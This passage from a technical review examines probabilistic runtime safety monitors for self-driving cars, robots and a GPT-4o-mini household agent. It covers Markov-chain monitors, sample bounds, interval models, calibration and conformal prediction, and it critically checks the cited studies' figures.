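*ProbGuard*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, builds a monitor in this way for software agents and self-driving cars. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts taken from the safety rule. For the stove rule, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. With *n* facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, and the designers delete impossible combinations. Describing a new domain took about 200 lines of code for household agents and 250 for cars.

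Some traffic rules include a deadline. For example, a car close to a red light must stop within 0.2 seconds, and a car approaching a yellow light must stop within 10 seconds. A Markov chain uses only the present state to predict the next one, and a list of present facts does not show how much time is left before a deadline, so the designers add a countdown to the state. The countdown starts when the rule first applies and stops when the car complies. If it runs out, the chain enters a violation state that it cannot leave.

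While the agent runs, the monitor translates each new situation into a state and looks up the probability of staying safe. For household agents, the designers computed these probabilities in advance, so a lookup took less than 50 milliseconds even with 32 states.

### How many runs are enough

*ProbGuard* uses a sample bound to decide when to stop collecting runs. The bound guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the safety probability computed from the learned chain is within a chosen margin of the true probability. *ProbGuard* sets the margin to 0.1 and the confidence to 95%.

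The simplest case is estimating one probability from independent runs. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient number of runs for a margin ε and an error rate δ:

runs = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(40) / 0.02 = 184.4

So 185 runs are enough, which is also the lowest figure that *ProbGuard* reports for its driving chains. The highest is 1,016.

A guarantee for every rule that someone might check against the chain requires many more observations, because small errors in the probabilities of single moves can cause large errors in the predicted risk. Suppose that in each tenth of a second a car has a probability of 0.00001 of entering a violation and the same probability of reaching safety, and otherwise stays as it is. It will eventually break the rule with probability 0.5. If the learned chain sets the first probability to zero, the predicted risk is zero, so an error of 0.00001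 in one move leads to an error of 0.5 in the predicted risk.

The bound measures this amplification with a "conditioning number", and the number of visits needed grows with its square. For household agents, which move steadily through a task, the conditioning number was between 1 and 481, and the bound required between 530 and 100,000 runs. Cars stay in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, and their conditioning number was between 10 million and 100 million. The designers therefore used plain counts for cars, without smoothing. The requirement of 185 to 1,016 runs applies to this version, which guarantees only the probability that the monitor checks while driving. Without smoothing, any move missing from the driving records again has a probability of zero.

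In the experiments, the designers used 30 runs per scenario in both domains. They acknowledge that this is far below the bound and say they wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data. Thirty runs determine a single probability only to within 0.25 by Hoeffding's inequality. Even the intended margin of 0.1 would be too coarse for the van, where the alarm thresholds were 0.05 and 0.10. A margin of 0.01 would require 18,445 runs.

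More runs cannot correct a poor choice of states, and *ProbGuard* acknowledges that its bound does not cover errors caused by an inadequate abstraction. Suppose the state "away" covers both short errands, which end in a violation 2% of the time, and long ones, which do so 18% of the time. If both are equally common, the estimate settles at 10%. More runs can make the margin around it as small as anyone likes, but the estimate will still be wrong for every errand, which was also the fault in the detector's 65%.

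### Warnings before a violation

The driving tests used Apollo, an open-source driving system, in simulated scenarios chosen because they lead to violations. The designers measured how long before each violation the monitor gave its first warning, and compared the monitor with REDriver, an earlier one that tracks how close measurements such as speed and distance are to breaking the rule. The monitor warns when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, it warns when the predicted violation probability exceeds 0.7, and at higher thresholds it warns at lower violation probabilities. The table gives warning times in seconds.

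| Scenario | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | REDriver, strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| 4. Red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
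| **False alarms on safe runs** | 0% | 75% | 100% | not reported |

The monitor warned before every violation at all three thresholds. At 0.7, it also raised an alarm on every safe run, so a warning 38.66 seconds ahead carried no information. Only the 0.3 threshold produced no false alarms. At that threshold, four warnings came at least six seconds ahead and three came less than a second ahead. A car at 50 km/h travels about five metres in 0.34 seconds, so it has hardly any time to brake. At its strictest setting, REDriver warned earlier than the monitor did at 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two, and at the same moment in two. Without REDriver's false-alarm rate, it is impossible to say which monitor is better.

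At a threshold of 0.5, the chain raised false alarms on three out of four safe runs, meaning it predicted that a violation was more likely than not. *ProbGuard* attributes this mainly to the strict threshold and partly to estimation error. The choice of scenarios is another likely cause, since a chain learned from situations that tend to end in violations will predict violations.

The predicted probabilities need to be read with care for the same reason. In the left-turn scenario (number 3), the chain gave a collision risk of 47.15% for a slow car with nobody in its way and 56.78% when another vehicle had priority. *ProbGuard* calls such predictions well calibrated but does not compare them with observed collision rates. The difference of about ten points between the two risks is also small compared with the 25-point margin of error for 30 runs.

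### Household agents

The household tests used simulated tasks and an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. When the probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its instructions. The warning named the rule, the current state and the risky move so that the agent could reconsider.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
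|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at 0.9 prevented almost all unsafe runs, but also more than four fifths of task completions. Warning at 0.9 resulted in about as many completed tasks as stopping at 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs. If an agent can change its plan, warning it early seems a better use of an uncertain estimate than stopping it late.

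Warnings can also make the estimate less accurate, because the chain describes an agent that received none and a warning may change the agent's behavior. Replacing the language model would change the probabilities too, and the monitor does not update them while it runs. Each such change requires new records, so data may remain scarce however long the agent has been in use.

### A range for each transition

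An interval model keeps a range for each move instead of a single probability, and the range narrows as records accumulate. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, describe an update rule for such ranges. Every range has a strength, the number of earlier visits it counts as being worth. The new lower end is

(strength × old lower end + occurrences) / (strength + visits)

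and the upper end follows from the same formula. Suppose the range for a move is 0.2 to 0.6 with a strength of 50, and that the move then occurs 30 times in 100 visits:

- lower end: (50 × 0.2 + 30) / (50 + 100) = 40/150 = 0.267
- upper end: (50 × 0.6 + 30) / (50 + 100) = 60/150 = 0.400

The old range is equivalent to 50 earlier visits in which the move occurred between 10 and 30 times. The new range is a third as wide and has a strength of 150.

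Each range in fact has a higher and a lower strength. The rule uses the higher one, as above, when the new frequencies fit the existing ranges. Otherwise, it uses the lower one for the end of the range that the data contradict, so that the new data move that end faster. Suppose the range is 0.2 to 0.3 with strengths of 10 and 100, and the move then occurs in 18 of 20 visits. If no other move from that state has become rarer than its own range allows, the lower end rises only to (20 + 18)/120 = 0.317, while the upper end rises to (3 + 18)/30 = 0.7. The range is now almost four times as wide, which illustrates Keynes's point that a surprising observation can widen the margin of error.

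Suilen and colleagues tested plans chosen to do well under the worst probabilities in the ranges, repeating each experiment 100 times. The tasks included a betting game and a simplified problem of avoiding aircraft collisions. Plans based on single probability estimates often performed worse than their model predicted. Actual performance was usually at or above the worst case calculated from the interval models.

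These ranges converge to the true probabilities as data grow, but they are not guaranteed to contain them at every stage. Suilen and colleagues used a starting range from almost 0 to almost 1 and a higher strength of 10. With these settings and a true probability of 0.3, the range contains 0.3 about 64% of the time after one batch of 100 visits, but only about 8% of the time after one batch of 10,000, because the range shrinks faster than the sampling error. Most of these later misses are tiny, since by then the range lies within about half a percentage point of the true probability.

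Hoeffding's inequality gives wider ranges with a stated guarantee. For 30 occurrences in 100 visits, the 95% range is 0.16 to 0.44. Covering a whole model is harder because all the moves must share the 5% error rate. In one of the models below, which has 8,667 moves, the same range widens to 0.05 to 0.55. A guarantee for the whole model therefore leaves ranges that are too wide to be of much use for moves with few visits.

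### The highest risk within the ranges

Skurka and colleagues monitor hidden states with interval models, which give probabilities as ranges. Their monitor reports the highest risk under any model that fits the ranges, given the observations so far. At the van, suppose the probability that a pedestrian is there lies between 0.15 and 0.25, and the step-out probability lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The violation probability then lies between 0.03 and 0.10, so the monitor reports 0.10. If the motion sensor detects movement, the highest risk still comes from the upper ends of both ranges, and the reported risk rises to 0.29. If the two probabilities were known to be exactly 0.2 and 0.3, it would rise to 0.2.

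This is meant to make the monitor cautious, so that it never reports a lower value than the ideal monitor. If the true model lies within the ranges, it is one of the models over which the monitor takes the maximum, so the result cannot be lower than the ideal monitor's value.

If the true model lies outside the ranges, the proof no longer applies. Suppose a pedestrian is present with probability 0.25 and steps out with probability 0.45. The true violation probability is 0.1125, but the monitor, which is meant to be cautious, reports only 0.10. One probability outside its range does not always make the report too low. If the pedestrian is instead present with probability 0.2, the true violation probability is 0.09, still below the reported 0.10. Many small errors of this kind among thousands of moves may therefore matter little in practice, because the monitor uses the unfavourable end of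 all the other ranges.

The truth can lie outside the set of models under consideration even without an unlucky sample. The designer may have merged states that behave differently, so that no model with that list of states is correct. The designer may also have omitted a possible move, such as the loose trolley at the van, which then has a probability of zero in every model in the set.

### Tests on simulated systems

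Skurka and colleagues tested their monitor on six simulated systems. The first is the board game snakes and ladders, where the "risk" is reaching the final square. The others are versions of their two-robot and runway examples. The last column gives the horizon.

| System | States | Possible moves | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 502 | 5 |
| Two robots, small | 1,001 | 3,878 | 20 |
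| Two robots, large | 2,161 | 8,667 | 20 |
| Airport A, small | 1,170 | 5,557 | 25 |
| Airport A, large | 10,760 | 56,577 | 35 |
| Airport B | 21,520 | 152,170 | 35 |

The experiments ran each method ten times and compared its predictions with the ideal monitor's on 500 test sequences, or 200 for the largest systems. One competing method learned a single probability for each move by simple counting.

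On the small robot system, which the paper describes as typical, the monitor with single estimates reported too low a risk on almost half the sequences. This is expected, since single estimates are about as likely to be too low as too high. The interval monitor almost always reported too high a risk. Most of the underestimates were small, but even a small one prevents an alarm if the operator's threshold lies between the estimate and the true risk. For some thresholds, the single-estimate monitor missed more dangerous runs than the ideal monitor would have. The interval monitor never missed more than the ideal monitor would have, and its false alarms stayed close to the ideal monitor's.

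To test the effect of having few observations, Skurka and colleagues built an additional system with 15 sections, each harder to reach than the one before. The single-estimate monitor had data from so few visits to the rare sections that it rated some highly dangerous sequences as nearly safe. In the same sections, the interval monitor's ranges stayed wide and it overestimated the risk. This is the study's most useful result for operators, because falsely low risk estimates are hardest to notice in rare situations.

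The interval monitor was no longer reliably cautious when some of the variables that define the state were withheld. In this coarse version of snakes and ladders, it underestimated the risk on a substantial number of sequences, though on fewer than the single-estimate monitor. At some thresholds it also missed more dangerous runs than the ideal monitor. The proof of convergence does not cover coarse models, which can group unlike states together. A range around the average probability for such a group need not contain the probability for any state in it.

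The methods failed in a different way on larger systems. On the large version of airport A and a coarse version of airport B, none of them learned a reasonable monitor. The interval monitor still erred on the safe side, but its reports were far from the ideal ones. On the full version of airport B, the test did not finish within 12 hours. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped collecting data too early and that violations were much rarer in these systems, both of which would leave the methods with too little data. Real systems usually have more states than these and rarer violations, so the results give little indication of how the method would perform on one.

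Skurka and colleagues also use the ranges to decide where to collect more data. For each test sequence, they compute the lowest and highest risk within the ranges. If the gap is wide, they run the simulator again from states that fit that sequence. On the coarse version of the large robot system, this brought the monitor much closer to the ideal one, and in one comparison the method matched ordinary sampling after visiting about two thirds as many states. On the small airport system it made little difference. The gap measures epistemic uncertainty about the prediction, and a rough measure is enough because it is used to choose the next simulation.

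Predicting with intervals also takes more computing time than predicting with single estimates. On the large robot system, a prediction with intervals took 20 milliseconds, about eleven times as long.

### Probability boxes in engineering

Structural engineers have a similar tool called a probability box, or p-box, which sets an upper and a lower bound on a cumulative distribution function. This function gives the probability that a quantity, such as the strength of a beam, is at most a given value. Li and colleagues distinguish two versions. A parametric p-box assumes a known type of distribution, such as the normal, and gives ranges for its mean and standard deviation. A distribution-free p-box allows any distribution between the bounds, including some that make no physical sense.

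Li and colleagues apply both the parametric and the distribution-free p-box to the structure whose failure probability was 0.0027 with exact figures. This time the average strength is between 45 and 55, with a standard deviation between 9 and 11, and the average load is between 18 and 22, with a standard deviation between 3 and 5. The parametric p-box gives a failure probability between 0.00005 and 0.028. The distribution-free one gives nearly the same range, up to 0.030. Li and colleagues consider these ranges too wide for a meaningful analysis and recommend finding out which further data would narrow them.

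As with the interval monitor, the upper bound is safe only if the true values lie inside the box. It must also be the real maximum over the box. Li and colleagues searched a million random combinations of the four figures and reported an upper bound of 0.0276 for the parametric case. The worst combination, which has the weakest average strength, the heaviest average load and the largest standard deviations, gives 0.0285. The reported bound is therefore slightly too low even when every range is correct. Skurka and colleagues avoid this problem because their algorithm computes the maximum exactly.

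Li and colleagues think the upper bound alone may be enough for judging an existing structure, but that using it to design a new one can be too conservative. An engineer can't determine how conservative from a p-box, because it doesn't show which values between the bounds are plausible. A p-box also has no built-in way to incorporate new measurements. Li and colleagues therefore turn to second-order distributions, like the Beta curves of the two robots, which require a prior. The update rule of Suilen and colleagues lies between p-boxes and second-order distributions. It updates ranges from data without assigning plausibility to the values inside them, but an engineer still has to choose the starting range and its strengths.

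## Calibration and coverage guarantees

The ranges for single transitions were only as good as the engineer's list of states. Comparing a monitor's predictions with what happened is another way to check it, and doesn't require knowing how the monitor works. With one more assumption, this comparison can also bound the errors on new cases.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

A monitor is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability *p*, the share that end in a violation is *p*. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, writes the condition as Pr(*Y* = 1 | prediction) = prediction, where *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Since few predictions are exactly equal, engineers sort them into bins of similar values and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

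ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |average prediction in bin − share of violations in bin|

The Brier score, which Udupa and Fu used to compare monitors, needs no bins. With *n* cases, the formula is:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × sum over cases of (prediction − outcome)²

Suppose the robot passes a thousand parked vans. Pedestrians stand behind 200 of them and step out from behind 60, exactly as the robot's model predicts. The table compares four monitors on this record.

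| Monitor | Reports | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.06 at every van | 0 | 0.0564 |
| Camera and motion sensor | 0.2 or 0.016 | 0 | 0.0502 |
| Clear view behind the van | 0.3 or 0 | 0 | 0.0420 |
| Clear view, exaggerated risk | 0.5 or 0 | 0.04 | 0.0500 |

The last monitor outputs 0.5 for the 200 vans with a pedestrian, where the true frequency is 0.3, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2 × |0.5 − 0.3| = 0.04.

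The first monitor always reports 0.06. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one crossing from another. It slows the robot at every van if the threshold is 0.05 and at none if the threshold is 0.10. The exaggerating monitor is badly calibrated, but it picks out the dangerous vans and has a better Brier score.

Calibration error therefore measures neither kind of uncertainty. The first three monitors have different information about the hidden pedestrian, yet all have an ECE of 0. The two robots that met 8 and 998 pedestrians also have an ECE of 0 if the true step-out rate is 0.3, because both output 0.06 at every van. The Brier score improves with better information, but it adds the two kinds of uncertainty together. The camera-only monitor's score of 0.0564 is the sum of 0.042 from the pedestrian's unpredictability and 0.0144 from the hidden state.

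### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to bound the next one, whatever method produced the predictions. Suppose a robot predicts a visible pedestrian's position one second ahead, and its designer wants a radius around the predicted point that contains the actual position at least 90% of the time.

1. Set aside cases that played no part in training, say 19 of them.
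2. Give each case an error score, here the distance between the predicted and the real position.
3. With *n* cases and an allowed miss rate α, compute (*n* + 1)(1 − α) and round up. This gives 20 × 0.9 = 18.
4. Take the 18th smallest score as the radius for new predictions.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling the order of all 20 would not change their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20. This holds for any distribution of the errors.

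With only 8 held-out cases, the rule needs the 9th smallest of 8 scores, which doesn't exist, so the radius has to be infinite. Even with enough cases, the 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all the sets of held-out cases the designer might have drawn. With 19 cases, if the scores vary continuously, the real coverage of the resulting radius follows a Beta(18,2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.9 and an 8% chance of falling below 0.8. With 999 cases, the standard deviation of the coverage is only about 0.01.

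Robot data often violate exchangeability. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so a thousand frames from one drive carry far less information than a thousand independent cases. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, notes that changes in operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors also shift the data, so guarantees from calibration data do not strictly hold in use.

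### Certificates from camera images

For a yes-or-no outcome, conformal prediction returns a set that contains "safe", "unsafe" or both. At the parked vans, a monitor that always returns "safe" is right 94% of the time, so it meets a 90% coverage guarantee without ever warning anyone.

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) calibrate safe and unsafe outcomes separately, so that the guarantee covers at least 90% of the unsafe cases. They draw a car's planned path on its front camera image and ask a vision-language model whether the path leads to a collision. A small classifier turns the model's internal activations into a probability. They set the alarm threshold using past scenes that resemble the present one, then correct it using separate held-out scenes.

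They tested this on 15,321 simulated frames from scenarios that were absent from the calibration data. Without calibration, the two models flagged 4.6% and 39.1% of the paths that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds. With calibration, the models flagged 89.6% and 88.4% of these paths, but also 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe ones. Since about one frame in six was unsafe, only a quarter of the first model's alarms came before a collision. There would be even more false alarms at the parked vans, because the pictures are identical and a monitor that must catch 90% of violations has to raise an alarm every time.

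A single threshold for all scenes would guarantee 90% if the frames were exchangeable, but it caught only 77.5% and 80.5%. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the frames are correlated and that the test scenarios differ from the calibration ones. They also found the results sensitive to the settings that determine which scenes count as similar. The figures near 90% are therefore experimental results that the theorem does not guarantee.

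In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) handle correlated frames by assuming exchangeability only between whole episodes. Their monitor uses small overhead images to estimate whether a rule has held over recent steps, and by what margin. It subtracts an error bound from the margin and certifies safety only if the result is positive. To get a bound that holds throughout an episode, they score each of 1,000 calibration episodes by its largest error.

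This stronger guarantee reduces the share of moments that can be certified. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, a rule about clearance in front of the robot always held over the last two steps. The better-performing of the two designs certified 98.9% of moments with a bound valid at one randomly chosen moment per episode, but 54.2% with a bound valid for the whole episode.

On real driving data from Waymo, coverage stayed above the 90% target for every rule. Coverage can be high even when a monitor misses violations, as with the monitor that always returns "safe". Drivers broke one of the rules in about 4% of moments. Under the random-moment bound, the same design's certificates for that rule were right 98.5% of the time, yet it certified 31.9% of the violations as safe.

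### Why the probability itself resists a guarantee

An operator might prefer an interval for the probability of a violation to a set of possible outcomes. Barber proves that no method can give a useful interval for individual cases without further assumptions. An interval that contains the true probability at least 95% of the time, for every possible distribution of the data, must also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time.

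The proof requires only that no input repeats exactly, which is realistic for camera images. If every image is new, the recorded outcomes fit a risk of 0.06 at every crossing just as well as a mixture of crossings where a violation is certain and crossings where safe passage is certain, as Dwork and colleagues pointed out. A risk interval that is valid in both cases often has to reach 0 or 1.

Barber also derives the minimum average length of these intervals. When the violation probability *p* is constant, above the allowed miss rate α and at most 1/2, the minimum is 1 − α/(2*p*). With *p* = 0.06 and α = 0.05, the intervals must average at least 0.58 in length, however much data is available. A designer who wants narrow intervals has to assume something about how risk varies between similar inputs, or settle for a statement about groups of inputs.

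### Three camera-driven machines

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses recent camera images and control commands to predict whether a machine will be safe a given number of frames later. The prediction covers only that frame, so a car that leaves the track and returns in time counts as safe.

The experiments use a simulated racing car, which must be on the track, and a simulated cart, which must keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright. They also use a Donkey Car, a small physical car that must stay in the right lane of a two-lane track.

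The comparison covers two kinds of predictor, with four network designs of each. A monolithic predictor maps images directly to a verdict. In a composite predictor, a world model (a network trained to predict what comes next) makes a forecast, and an evaluator judges it. The table shows one of each kind at the longest horizon: a monolithic convolutional network, and a composite predictor that compresses images into discrete codes and forecasts them with a transformer. The F1 score combines the share of "safe" verdicts that were right with the share of safe cases recognised, and a perfect score is 100.

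| Machine and horizon | Predictor | F1 score | Unsafe cases called safe | ECE before correction | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 180 frames | Monolithic | 73.83 | 54.11% | 0.1390 | 0.0090 |
| | Composite | 79.03 | 35.72% | 0.0515 | 0.0002 |
| Cart pole, 30 frames | Monolithic | 95.21 | 34.39% | 0.7393 | 0.0057 |
| | Composite | 88.21 | 28.28% | 0.2589 | 0.0111 |
| Donkey Car, 90 frames | Monolithic | 77.18 | 42.83% | 0.2798 | 0.0745 |
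| | Composite | 77.18 | 41.92% | 0.2209 | 0.1455 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that composite predictors do better over long horizons, but their results only partly support this. At the longest horizon on the cart pole and the Donkey Car, three composite designs each had a higher F1 score than the monolithic design of the same type, but the monolithic convolutional network tied with the best composite predictor. On the racing car at 180 frames, the composite predictor in the table beat all four monolithic ones, but the other three composite designs scored lower than all of them. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, found monolithic predictors better at long horizons. However, composite predictors often called fewer unsafe cases safe, which may matter more.

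The probabilities were corrected by fitting a curve from the network's raw score to the observed frequency of safety on held-out data. For the racing car, isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never decreases, gave the best fit. The correction lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in 71 of 72 comparisons. It worked less well on the physical car, where one predictor still had an ECE of 0.2354 at 90 frames.

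The size of the improvement is uncertain for the cart pole. The ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score on the same predictions, because averaging errors within a bin cannot make them larger. Before correction, the monolithic network in the table had a Brier score of 0.1895 at 30 frames, so its ECE could be at most 0.44, but the reported ECE is 0.74. One of the two figures must be wrong or come from different data.

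A low ECE also did not mean that a predictor was informative. One composite predictor for the racing car had an ECE of 0.0002 at 60 frames and a Brier score of 0.1666. If 21% of the cases were unsafe, a monitor that always predicted a 21% chance of a violation would get about the same Brier score.

### What the intervals cover

Mao and colleagues then attach an interval to each corrected probability:

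1. Sort the validation cases by predicted chance of safety and cut them into bins of equal size.
2. Draw *N* cases at random from a bin, putting each back after drawing it, and repeat this *M* times.
3. For each draw, compute the gap between the average prediction and the share of cases that were in fact safe.
4. Rank the gaps and take the conformal quantile as the bin's bound *c*.

In use, the monitor finds the bin for its prediction and reports the prediction plus or minus *c*. On test data, the calibration error was within *c* 96.24% of the time for the racing car, 96.09% for the cart pole and 98.52% for the Donkey Car, against a target of 95%. The average values of *c* were 0.092, 0.041 and 0.063, respectively. For the racing car, a predicted violation probability of 0.06 would typically have a range of 0 to about 0.15, which includes both alarm thresholds used at the van.

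The guarantee applies to averages within bins of similar predictions. If a bin contains vans with a risk of 0.3 and vans with a risk of 0, in the usual proportions, its average is 0.06, and a narrow interval around 0.06 is correct for the bin but wrong for every van in it. Mao and colleagues state that the guarantee is relative to the fixed validation data. Formally, it covers another random draw from the same bin, so coverage on separate test data is additional evidence.

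The width of the interval for the observed share of violations among *N* cases reflects both the predictor's error and chance variation in the outcomes, so it does not measure epistemic uncertainty alone. The width also depends on *N*, which the engineer chooses. Suppose a bin's predictions are all 0.3 and exactly right. The observed share will be within about 0.09 of 0.3 in 95% of draws of 100 cases, and within about 0.009 in 95% of draws of 10,000, although the predictor's error is zero at both sizes.

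### Shifted images and adaptation without labels

A world model's forecasts look blurred or distorted, so an evaluator trained on real camera images may misjudge them. To measure this, Mao and colleagues labelled 500 strongly distorted forecasts by hand for each machine. In the racing task, the standard evaluator's F1 score fell from 99.56 on normal images to 63.94 on the distorted forecasts, and the share of unsafe images it classified as safe rose from 0.42% to 52.78%.

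The proposed remedy is test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network while it is in use, without correct answers to learn from. The method, MEMO, makes several altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast. It averages the evaluator's probabilities over the copies, then changes the network's parameters by one small step that lowers the entropy of that average.

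| Machine | Unsafe called safe, standard | Unsafe called safe, adapted | F1, standard | F1, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 52.78% | 7.07% | 63.94 | 81.65 |
| Cart pole | 21.51% | 16.72% | 67.21 | 76.52 |
| Donkey Car | 18.25% | 9.15% | 93.03 | 94.14 |

The gain in the racing task is large and does not come from labelling every image unsafe. If half of the 500 images were safe, the two F1 scores imply that both evaluators recognised a little over 70% of the safe ones. The adapted evaluator lost about two points of F1 on normal images. The gains on the other machines were smaller.

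Adaptation has a different effect on the probabilities themselves, making a properly unsure evaluator surer of whichever answer it already leaned towards. Suppose the evaluator gives two altered copies of an image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being safe. The average, 0.6, has an entropy of 0.971 bits. Of this, 0.675 bits come from the uncertainty within each answer and 0.296 from the disagreement between them, which is a sign of ignorance. Adaptation lowers the total entropy, which tends to reduce both parts. It pushes an average of 0.6 towards 1 and an average of 0.4 towards 0, although the evaluator has received no new information about the image.

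Work on image classifiers confirms the danger. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that lowering entropy over altered copies of an image drives a model towards overconfidence, regardless of how uncertain the image is. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), a related method tripled the calibration error on noisy images. That method kept adapting from image to image, while MEMO adapts to each one separately, so this result may overstate the harm here. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports that two runs of one method, differing only in their random seed, ended with almost the same entropy (0.247 and 0.241) but with accuracies of 45.1% and 34.6%.

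Mao and colleagues report F1 scores and error rates for the shifted images, not calibration errors, so their results do not support their claim that adaptation maintains calibration. A designer who wants to use an adapted evaluator's probabilities, and not only its verdicts, would have to recalibrate them on labelled shifted images.

### Can the interval widen for an unfamiliar trajectory?

Adaptation addresses distorted images of familiar situations. For trajectories unlike those in training, Mao and colleagues rely on the conformal intervals. They argue that the predicted chance of safety will naturally reflect higher uncertainty, which will widen the intervals and alert the controller.

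The procedure computes each bin's bound in advance, so the interval does not necessarily widen for an unfamiliar trajectory. Its width can change only if the prediction falls in another bin. For example, if predictions near 0.98 have a bound of 0.01, a car on a dry, straight road and a car on ice that both have a predicted safety probability of 0.98 get the same interval of 0.97 to 0.99. If cars on that ice stay safe only 70% of the time, the interval is far too high, and the output gives no sign of the error.

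The argument works only if the network becomes less confident on unfamiliar input. Networks often stay confident, and an evaluator adapted to be confident is even more likely to. The calibration and test data were random splits of the same collection, so the reported coverage does not show how the network behaves on unfamiliar input. Even if the interval did widen, the guarantee would not apply, because the new trajectory is not exchangeable with the calibration trajectories.

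A local threshold like that of Marques and colleagues varies with the scene but has the same weakness far from the data. The weights on past scenes always add up to 1, however distant those scenes are, so a scene unlike any past scene gets the threshold of whichever ones are nearest.

### Replacing exchangeability

Several methods keep some guarantee when the data shift, each by assuming something else.

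| Method | What it assumes instead | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal | Only the inputs shift, by a known ratio | Average coverage |
| Robust conformal | The shift is no larger than a stated limit | Average coverage for any such shift |
| Adaptive conformal | Feedback arrives after each prediction | The long-run share of misses |

Weighted conformal prediction weights each held-out calibration case by the ratio of its input's frequency in use to its frequency in calibration. The method assumes that inputs may become more or less frequent but that the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same (Pournaderi, 2026, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*). In one of Pournaderi's examples, some inputs are 21 times as common in use as in calibration, and standard bounds are then as loose as they would be with a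 calibration set 21 times smaller. According to *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), if engineers have to estimate the ratio from data, the estimate can be far too high where calibration cases are rare, which causes a loss of coverage.

Hidden states undermine this assumption. Suppose the robot moves to a street near a school, where a pedestrian stands behind a parked van with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2. The violation probability rises from 0.06 to 0.15, but the pictures look the same, so all the weights stay at 1 and the method makes no correction for the higher risk.

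Robust conformal prediction covers such changes if the designer can bound their size. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the shift depends on something observable, such as traffic density. The planner measures this quantity, generates matching artificial calibration data, and enlarges the resulting prediction regions by a margin for any remaining difference. In a simulated two-lane corridor with ten shifted environments, five of them unseen in training, the enlarged regions reached the 90% coverage target in all ten. Without the margin, plans made once at the start sometimes led to collisions.

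The weak point is the limit on the shift, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge nobody can know without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new environment or from similar environments. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) strengthens the guarantee to hold with high probability for the particular calibration sample, not only on average, but it also needs a stated limit on the shift.

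Adaptive conformal prediction assumes nothing about how the data arise. It adjusts the working miss rate after every prediction:

new rate = old rate + λ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last region failed to contain the truth and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 0.1 to 0.055, which enlarges the next region. Each success raises the rate by 0.005. After *T* steps, the share of misses differs from the target by at most (0.9 + λ)/(*T*λ), which is 0.019 after 1,000 steps.

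Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use this rule to correct a robot's world model. At each step, their adaptive filter compares the model's predicted state with the one inferred from the new image, then evaluates safety at the worst state within the resulting region. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in training. An ensemble's disagreement stayed low there, and the earlier safety filters let the car collide. The observed prediction error rose immediately, however, and the adaptive filter steered the car away in time.

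This guarantee holds only on average over time, so a few misses at the wrong moment can still cause a crash. It also concerns errors in the model's internal representation, not collisions. An unlimited region would stop the robot altogether, so Cao and Bansal cap its size. Their theorem for the capped region again assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration ones.

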